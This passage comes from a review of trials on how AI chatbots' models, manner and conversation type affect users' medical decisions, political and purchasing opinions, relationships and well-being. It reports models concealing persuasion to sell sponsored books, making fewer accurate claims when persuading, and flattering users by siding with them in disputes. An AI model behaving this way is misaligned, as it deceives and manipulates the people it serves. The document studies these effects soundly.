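|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
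| Relevant conditions per final answer from users (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

The interval for the control group was 0.55–0.67.

Some of the loss came from what users told the models. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. One user with gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked only narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little room to suggest anything else.

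The models also gave inconsistent answers. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Here, one detail from the user changed the advice more than switching models typically would.

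The largest loss came at the end, when users decided which suggestions to accept. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right 34% of the time, so users were hardly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but users included one in their final answers in about a third at most.

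Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, but its users gave the weakest final answers. Its lead in conversation may be due to chance, because each percentage has a margin of about 6 points. The gap between the final answers of GPT-4o's users and Command R+'s users is more likely to be real, because the two intervals barely overlap. The choice of model may therefore have affected how well people understood their symptoms, even though it had no detectable effect on what they decided to do.

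The search covered conditions, so it doesn't directly explain why the decisions were so similar. People may have mostly relied on their own judgment about whether to see a doctor. The control group was right about as often as the others, and people in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. If users give a model's recommendation little weight, a better model won't change their decisions much.

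### How well benchmarks and simulated users predicted the results

Developers usually test medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models scored higher on these questions than their users did on the scenarios in 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario for choosing a course of action, and in all 30 for identifying conditions. A high exam score for a scenario was also a poor predictor of how well people would do on it.

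The researchers then repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated users did much better than real people, choosing the right course of action in 57.3% of conversations and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. They also varied far too little, since in 26 of the 30 pairings either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

Simulated users were of some use in predicting which decisions people would find hard. With GPT-4o as the adviser, the slope relating real users' scores to simulated users' scores was 0.33, with a margin of 0.25. The simulated scores were mostly 0 or 100%, so real people scored roughly 33 points higher on the scenarios that simulated users always got right than on those they always got wrong. The slopes for the other two models were 0.31 and 0.20, and neither was clearly above zero. For naming conditions, all three slopes were close to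 zero or negative.

These results are a reason to be cautious about the studies with simulated users, such as SIM-VAIL. Much of the difference SIM-VAIL found between chatbots might disappear with real users, as it did here. Real users might also react more strongly than simulated ones to a warm or harmful reply. Three models are too few to show whether tests with simulated users can at least identify the best model for real people.

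### Persuasion on political issues

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to move the person towards a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

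The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions in each conversation. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible. The others were to provide facts and evidence, tell stories, listen to the person's views before arguing, appeal to the person's moral values, point out that other people agreed, argue as politicians do in parliamentary debates, or choose freely among these strategies. Because models and strategies varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each.

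They also separated the effects of model size and post-training, which usually go together. They isolated size by giving the same conversational post-training to open models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They isolated post-training by comparing the August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o, which they treated as equally large and different only in post-training, although OpenAI has not published the size of either. The table puts the main results on one scale.

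| Change | What it belongs to | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | Model (post-training) | 3.50 |
| Facts and evidence instead of a plain instruction to persuade | Method | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much training compute | Model (size) | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the user | Method | 0.43 |

Training compute is the amount of calculation used in a model's main training. On the trend in the table, matching the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o would take about 160 times as much compute. The trend was clear among the open models with identical post-training, at 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, it was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were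 probably much larger.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. Training open models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations added 0.26 points, which was not significant. They had more success when the model wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This added 2.32 points for open models and made a small model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. This approach is hard to classify as a change in model or in method, because it changed how replies were selected but not the model that wrote them.

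### Did the model matter more than the method?

The table compares the extremes for models but a less extreme pair for strategies, so its larger figure for post-training doesn't show that post-training matters more than strategy. Of the four leading models in the final experiment, the newer GPT-4o was the most persuasive, at 11.76 points above the control group, and the older one was the least persuasive, at 8.62. The 3.50 in the table comes from a direct comparison of the two, which used a slightly different calculation. The strategy figure, 2.29 points, compares the best instruction with the plain one. Listening first and appealing to moral values both did significantly worse than the plain instruction, so the gap between the best and worst strategies was larger than 2.29 points.

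How much size matters also depends on which models someone is realistically choosing between. The smallest and largest models in the experiments differed by nearly five orders of magnitude in training compute, or more than 7 points on the trend. Someone choosing between a tiny model on a laptop and a leading commercial one can therefore expect size to matter a lot. Between two leading models, size probably matters less than post-training.

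Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 more than it helped the older GPT-4o. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The advantage of its post-training therefore depended partly on the instruction, which the single figure of 3.5 points doesn't show.

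Post-training and strategy may have affected persuasiveness in the same way, through the number of factual claims the model made. Across all conditions, that number explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that the researchers could attribute to the conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had post-trained. Some of the apparent effect of the model may therefore come from the method it uses by default.

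The newer GPT-4o was the most persuasive model, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. The older version would therefore rank higher if the two were judged by how well they inform people. When the researchers told the newer version to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

### Do the two trials conflict?

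The medical trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the persuasion trial, so the results are easier to reconcile than they look. By the formula for sample size in the section on common factors, 1,200 answers split between two groups give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues report their effects in points on a 100-point scale, where opinions might plausibly have a standard deviation of 20 to 30 points. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o would then be 0.12 to 0.18 standard deviations.

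It would also account for less than 1% of the variance in people's final opinions, well below the 5% typical of human therapists, though therapists usually see a patient many times and these conversations lasted minutes. The persuasion trial had enough participants to detect such a small effect.

The tasks also differ in how much they depend on the user. To benefit from medical advice, a person has to describe the right symptoms, recognise the right suggestion and act on it. In the persuasion trial, the researchers chose the issue and the position to argue for, and a person only had to read the replies and respond. A difference between models is more likely to affect the result when less depends on the user. This explanation fits both trials, but neither tested it.

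Persuasion on an assigned issue is a poor proxy for advice, because participants hadn't asked for help and didn't benefit from moving closer to the researchers' chosen position. Listening first worked poorly in this trial, but it might work well with Chris, whose model had no information about the relationship beyond what Chris had typed. The medical trial is closer to ordinary advice, although its participants were imagining the symptoms and had no reason to feel frightened.

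Neither trial settles whether the model matters more than the kind of help when people seek advice. The medical trial didn't vary the method, so it can't show whether telling the models to ask about symptoms before answering would have helped. It does show that switching between these models was not enough.

### Newer models and human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the persuasion trial, compared more recent models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The models in the experiments on political opinions included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. All were instructed to use facts and evidence, so the comparison between models held the method constant. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, but the main results pool the models because the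 researchers mainly wanted to compare AI with people.

In one experiment, the researchers limited the models in some conversations to messages of about 55 words, with a delay of about 92 seconds, to match the debaters. Without these limits, the models wrote about 294 words almost instantly. The limits reduced persuasion by 4.2 points, more than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, and left the models no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

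The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 under these limits. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer distinguishable from zero. They didn't assign the number of claims at random, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment itself. But it suggests that AI and human persuaders had different effects mainly because of how much each could say.

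The differences between individual human persuaders in this study can also be compared with therapist effects. Within each group of persuaders, the standard deviation in effectiveness was only about 0.7 points, so a persuader one standard deviation above the average would be about 1.4 points more effective than one equally far below. The differences between groups were larger. Randomly recruited members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, and coached debaters moved them by 9.7.

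Among the people who took the follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If differences between models fade at the same rate, a gap of 3.5 points would shrink to about half a point.

### A crossed trial with current models

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a trial in which people did ask for recommendations. In it, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book that they expected to receive. Of these, 1,610 used a chatbot that ran on one of five models, assigned at random, and the rest used an ordinary search page. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", and the main outcome was whether people chose one.

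The table covers four kinds of chat. In the first two rows, the chatbot either just listed sponsored books first or tried to persuade people to choose them. In the other two, it tried to persuade them after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels, or while hiding that it was doing so. Each cell has about 80 people.

| Kind of chat | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek v3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 235B | Average |
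|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored books listed first | 28.7% | 37.5% | 25.9% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Persuasion | 47.6% | 67.9% | 64.2% | 62.5% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 60.0% | 55.6% | 52.6% | 48.7% | 60.5% | 55.5% |
| Concealed persuasion | 33.3% | 42.5% | 28.7% | 50.6% | 48.1% | 40.7% |
| Average | 42.4% | 50.9% | 42.9% | 45.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

The crossed design covers every combination of model and kind of chat, so a rough calculation can divide up the variance. Choosing a sponsored book is a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 46%, so its total variance is 0.46 × 0.54, or 0.248. The variance of the four averages for kinds of chat is 0.0179, or 7% of the total. The variance of the five averages for models is 0.0010, or 0.4%, and the interaction adds 0.0034, or 1.4%. Chance alone would produce about half of the model and interaction figures,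 but very little of the 7% for kinds of chat.

The kind of chat therefore mattered far more than the model. But the kinds included a chatbot with no instruction to persuade, and telling a model to sell something is a much bigger change than telling it which arguments to use. The researchers also tested the labelled and concealed versions in a separate experiment a few weeks after the others, so the use of different samples could explain some of the gap between kinds of chat.

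Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between pairs of models within any kind of chat, after correcting for the number of comparisons. They conclude that the ability to persuade is a property of current leading models as a class. But with about 80 people per cell, the trial could have missed large differences. Even a 22-point gap between Gemini and DeepSeek in concealed persuasion wasn't significant. Across the whole table, the differences between models vary with the kind of chat somewhat more than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.02 by a rough test). GPT-5.2 was the only model to sell clearly more sponsored books with the warning and labels than without them. The best model for a seller may therefore depend on the kind of chat.

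Neither the model nor the kind of chat detectably affected the outcomes closest to the reader's interests. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it in each group, whether they used the search page or one of the four kinds of chat. Their confidence that the book suited them also hardly varied. Since the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, a person who picked one didn't necessarily end up with a worse book.

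### Health and well-being

The models in the medical trial date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between a model's knowledge and what users learn from it. Tests of newer health tools on written cases can't answer this, because they leave out the user. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites one such test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in 2026. In that test, ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failures depend partly on how researchers set up the test. If so, a model's score on written cases may not reliably predict even what the model would advise in an ordinary conversation.

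None of the trials above measured whether people's lives went better afterwards. A 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but that their well-being did not improve. Models could still differ in their effects, since an average benefit of zero could result from one model helping people while another harmed them.

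## Trials that alter one model's manner or the kind of conversation

When two models produce different results, the cause could be their character, their competence or the length of their replies. Some researchers have therefore used a single model and changed only its manner, the kind of conversation, or both. In the most informative of these trials, a warmer manner mainly changed how people felt about the AI, while the kind of conversation had more effect on how much they relied on it and confided in it. Neither a warmer manner nor more personal conversation improved people's well-being.

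### Changing a model's warmth from inside

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the warmth of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They used a steering vector, which alters a model's internal activity without changing its instructions.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers represents each piece of the text so far, and the next layer works from those numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer while the model is running:

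$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's own list, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the strength. When $\lambda$ is zero, the model behaves as usual. In this study, positive values made it warmer and negative values made it colder.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 training examples, each with two possible replies to the same message. One reply was "relationship-seeking", which could mean that it joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of its own or showed an interest in getting to know the user. The other was formal and distant. Training adjusted $v$ to raise this score across the examples:

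$$S = d\left[\log\frac{P(\text{warm} \mid h + dv)}{P(\text{warm} \mid h)} - \log\frac{P(\text{cold} \mid h + dv)}{P(\text{cold} \mid h)}\right]$$

The first fraction is the factor by which the vector changes the probability of the warm reply, and the second is the corresponding factor for the cold reply. Here $d$ is +1 when the vector is added and −1 when it is subtracted. If adding the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the score is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. A vector with no effect scores zero. Training used both values of $d$, so subtracting the vector had to make the model colder.

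A written instruction would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to abandon it. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation. Warmth shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale in models following written instructions, but by less than 0.25 points in the steered model. However, the steering strength in this test was 1.5, slightly beyond the range in the main trial.

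The vector barely affected the model's coherence or its scores on most standard tests, but the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The warm versions therefore also agreed with people more readily, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two traits.

### Manner and conversation in the same trial

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths between −1 and +1. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters, such as health, work and relationships, or British policy questions on which the model argued for one side. The model remembered earlier conversations with half of the participants. Each of the 20 combinations of strength, topic and memory had about 100 people.

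The table shows how much two of these changes moved people's answers on scales from 0 to 100. The first column compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, and the second compares emotional conversations with political ones.

| Outcome | Warm instead of cold manner | Emotional instead of political conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
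| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Finding the AI engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Liking the AI | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Feeling comfortable confiding in it | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |

Whether manner or the kind of conversation matters more depends on the outcome measured. Manner had about three times as much effect as the kind of conversation on whether people said they felt understood, but the kind of conversation had more effect on their reported reliance.

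Some of these differences follow from how the questions were worded. The reliance score included whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. Someone who talks about sleeping badly has more to act on than someone who debates tax policy, so part of the 8.6 points may not reflect attachment. The two conversations also differed in both request and method, since the topics were different and the model argued a case in one and gave support in the other.

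The size of the effect of manner depends on the settings Kirk and colleagues chose. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same warmth scale, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to a strength of 0.28. Few users of ordinary chatbots will have used a model nearly as cold as the coldest setting, so switching between two popular models might change people's feelings less than the table suggests.

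Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Testing only the two extreme settings would have missed this peak and underestimated how much warmth can matter.

The effects also changed over the month. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Between the first and fourth weeks, the effect of emotional conversation on reliance grew from 7.2 to 10.1 points, and its effect on confiding grew from 4.2 to 9.3. Many comparisons of models last for a single conversation, when differences in manner are most noticeable and the kind of conversation has had little time to take effect.

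About 23% of participants liked the AI less as time went on but were sadder each week when the conversations ended, a pattern that worried the researchers. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a warm manner added one such person for every 23 exposed to it, and so did emotional conversation. The two together added one for every 11, close to the sum of the separate effects, so there is no clear sign of an interaction here. These estimates rest on one-sided tests and on sorting people by the direction of fairly noisy trends, so they are rougher than the figures in the table.

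### Well-being after a month, or after one conversation

Before and after the four weeks, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health was 0.04, also not significant.

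The trial was large enough for these results to be informative. By the conversion given earlier, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance, compared with about 5% for human therapists. But therapists treat people who seek help for a problem, whereas these participants were a cross-section of the public, and most had less room to improve. The result therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect on people in distress.

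Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). To check whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people from a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. A month later, those people had about the same emotional health as participants who had held emotional conversations every weekday. Participants who had discussed politics were doing slightly better than either group. Talking to an AI about personal problems may therefore have done no harm but taken time people could have spent on something better for them. This is tentative because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other.

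Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial closer to ordinary advice. They had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the model's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had also received plenty of advice, about their hobbies.

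Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, but by the follow-up the two groups were indistinguishable. Depression or anxiety had clearly worsened in around 6–8% of people in every group. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. One explanation is that people who are ready to make changes tend both to follow advice and to feel better.

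Every group in the trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did. A filter also removed harmful-looking replies that would otherwise have reached 22 participants, so the results are weak evidence about the rare conversations in which advice goes badly wrong.

Luettgau and colleagues also varied the model's setup for participants who discussed a problem. The model had a minimal or a more detailed safety prompt, was told to give general or actionable advice, and did or didn't have personal information about the user. The safety and actionability instructions had no detectable effect on whether people followed the advice or how they felt afterwards. But the trial is a weak test of whether method matters, because neither instruction changed the model's behaviour much. On a measure of how densely the model gave advice, conversations about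 problems and hobbies differed by 0.52, while the safety instruction lowered the score by 0.04 and the actionability instruction raised it by 0.02.

### Voice, text and topic

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI that tested every combination of three ways of talking to ChatGPT and three kinds of topic. The 981 participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They typed, spoke to a voice with a professional manner or spoke to a more expressive one. Some could talk about anything, while others had a daily personal topic, such as what they were grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how history had shaped technology.

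The table shows the estimated differences at the end of the trial, for people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. The scales run from 1 to 4 or 5, and higher scores are worse.

| Outcome | Neutral voice instead of text | Engaging voice instead of text | Personal instead of open topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the AI | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
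| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

All these effects are small, and neither voice nor topic clearly mattered more. Comparing the two voices is the best test of manner, since both groups were speaking. Their outcomes differed by 0.01 to 0.04, so the more expressive voice seems to have made very little difference to them. People did spend more time with it, averaging 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text.

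That difference in time makes the apparent benefit of voice doubtful. People who used the chatbot longer were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, even allowing for how they had started. If voice leads people to talk longer, and talking longer harms them, then comparing people with equal time leaves out that harm. But people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more as a result. Fang and colleagues didn't assign conversation length, so the trial can't establish whether talking longer made people lonelier or the reverse.

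Personal topics lowered dependence in the trial by Fang and colleagues, whereas emotional conversations increased reliance in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the trials used different comparison conversations and different measures. Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with whatever people chose to talk about, which could be just as personal, and measured distress at being without the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compared emotional conversations with policy debates and included the use of advice in their measure of reliance.

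### One model as four kinds of therapist

None of these trials compared established methods of helping people. *All Therapies Are Equal* (Liu, 2025), an MIT master's thesis, did so with scripted AI patients. Liu instructed GPT-4.1-mini to act as a therapist from one of four schools: CBT, psychodynamic therapy, narrative therapy (which helps people retell the story of their problem) and solution-focused therapy (which concentrates on goals and small next steps). Liu tested each therapist with and without an extra step in which the model reflected on the patient's state of mind. The resulting eight versions held 240 sessions.

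Solution-focused therapy produced a projected improvement of about 4 points on a standard 0-to-27 depression questionnaire, significantly more than the other three therapies. Patients' immediate distress fell by a similar, modest amount with all four, and the extra reflection changed neither result.

The greater improvement with solution-focused therapy was only projected, so it is weak evidence against the Dodo bird verdict, the claim that all schools of therapy work about equally well, for AI therapists. Solution-focused therapy asks patients to imagine a future in which things have gone well. A language model that has just played a patient describing that future may well predict a better score, whether or not a real person would have recovered. The schools did equally well on distress in the moment, a measure less prone to this problem.

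Liu suggests that language models are currently good at brief therapies with clear rules. If so, the advantage of solution-focused therapy would depend on the model as well as the method, and it might disappear with a model that handled the longer, less structured therapies better.

### Models that agree with the user

The warm versions of Llama were also more sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement and tone separately. In one experiment, 804 Americans imagined being in a dispute in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't, written in either a friendly or a machine-like style.

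People whose AI took their side felt more in the right, by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or put things right, by 1.5 points. The friendly style made no significant difference to either judgment. When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had taken their side.

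In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The effects were in the same direction but smaller, at 1.0 points for feeling in the right and 0.5 points for willingness to make repairs. This may be because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about someone else's.

According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, the sycophantic version was told to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other version was told to treat them as unjustified. The experiment therefore compared an AI that took the user's side with one that took the other side. These gaps may come partly from the second version making people feel guilty, and the published article acknowledges that there was no neutral version.

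Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral comparison. They made it by taking ordinary GPT-4o replies and removing any validating language in a second pass. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic version didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version did. This suggests that the critical version accounts for part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement, so a neutral comparison may understate the effect of sycophancy.

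Ibrahim and colleagues then followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Three groups used an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and a fourth had no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. People with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions afterwards than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people as before. Their satisfaction seems to have dropped because the AI made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did.

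This difference is 0.20 standard deviations, or about 1% of the variance. Together with the short-term experiments, it is reasonable evidence that one trait of a model can affect people's relationships when the model and the topics are the same. The three AI styles didn't differ in their effect on people's emotional well-being, and the sycophantic version didn't make people less open to being wrong than the neutral one did.

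Users can't be relied on to avoid the sycophantic version. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to choose it because it made them feel understood than because its advice was useful. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic and critical versions as equally objective. It also reports that telling a model to start its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

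### What the AI knows about the user

An AI that knows something about the user can tailor its advice. This knowledge is part of the method, since any model can be used with or without it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory of earlier conversations had almost no effect on the outcomes, though most people would expect a large one. Participants noticed the difference, rating the AI's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. Memory made them see the AI as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points, but it didn't make the AI more likeable or helpful, or improve their well-being.

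*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested two kinds of personalisation with 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's had neither. Feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session in all three groups, or 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth. The average difference between any two groups was at most 0.06 points. The change over repeated use was ten times as large as any effect of personalisation, but some of it may have come from answering the same questions every day, since the study had no group without a chatbot.

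After the first session, the group with conversation summaries was less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation, even though there were no earlier conversations to summarise yet. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the chatbots in both personalised groups had extra instructions about how to tailor their replies, which may explain the difference. The experiment was meant to vary the information the chatbot had, but these instructions also changed its manner.

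After the five days, people whose chatbot had no personalisation, or was personalised with a memory, had become less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot was personalised with the questionnaire profile showed no such drop. The researchers suggest that a profile feels more obviously mechanical, so the chatbot is less of a substitute for a friend, but they didn't test this.

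Luettgau and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o personal information raised the proportion of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People whose model had this information also had slightly better well-being at follow-up than those whose model lacked it, but they did no better than people who had chatted about hobbies. Across the three trials, personalisation affected some outcomes, but none of the effects was large.

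### Would another model give the same results?

A trial with one model can't show whether its results hold for other models. The trials by Luettgau, Fang and Ibrahim and their colleagues all used GPT-4o, as did the live conversations in Cheng and colleagues' study, so any results they share may hold only for GPT-4o. For example, GPT-4o may not have been very good at helping with personal problems, which could explain why discussing one brought no more lasting benefit than discussing hobbies.

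The same instructions can produce higher-rated advice from one model than from another. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 an identical system prompt and the same 50 posts from an online forum about self-discipline. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and coaches, rated the replies without knowing where they came from. They preferred GPT-4o on every measure except sycophancy, on which GPT-5 did slightly better. The raters judged only single replies, and nobody followed the advice, but the ratings are a reason to doubt that a trial with GPT-4o would have had the same result with GPT-5.

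Some effects of manner carry over between models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models of very different sizes to give warmer replies. All five then made more mistakes on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, with error rates rising by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. The researchers also retrained three of the models to be colder, and those didn't get consistently worse, so the extra mistakes seem to come from the warmth rather than the retraining itself. No users took part, so the study doesn't show whether warmth would affect people's reliance or well-being in the same way with all five models.

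## Records of real use and changes of model version

These trials reveal little about the rare conversations that go badly wrong, but the companies' records contain many of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to about 1.2 million people, compared with three in a trial of 2,000 ordinary users.

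Records also contain real requests, often about decisions people were facing. But nobody assigned these people to a model, and the records rarely show what happened to them afterwards.

### Rates by topic

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a random sample of a million conversations with Claude. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000, and in roughly 38,000 of those the user asked what to do in their own life. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether Claude's replies were sycophantic, for example by giving undeserved praise or abandoning a position when challenged.

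Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The average rate for all other topics was about 7%. A common fault was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

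Anthropic partly blames pressure from users. They pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% of the others, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback adds 9 points wherever it occurs, the 6-point difference in how often users pushed back would explain only about half a point of the 18-point gap in sycophancy between relationships and other topics. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships, something else explains most of the gap.

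*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It counted those that could weaken a user's autonomy because the AI confirmed a doubtful belief, made a moral judgment for the user or took over a personal decision. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest on a four-level scale. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, 5% for health, and under 1% for software. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which isn't a demanding standard with only four levels.

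When the AI risked distorting a user's beliefs, those beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. Some replies declared someone a narcissist, much like the diagnosis Chris wanted. A few users returned to say they regretted sending a message the AI had written. The researchers found signs of actions like this in 0.018% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate because most people wouldn't return to report it.

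Topic is only a rough guide to the kind of help a person wants. Dana and Chris would both count as asking about relationships, although one wanted help with a conversation and the other a diagnosis. People who ask about relationships may also be more upset than people who ask about software, so differences between topics partly reflect differences between users.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

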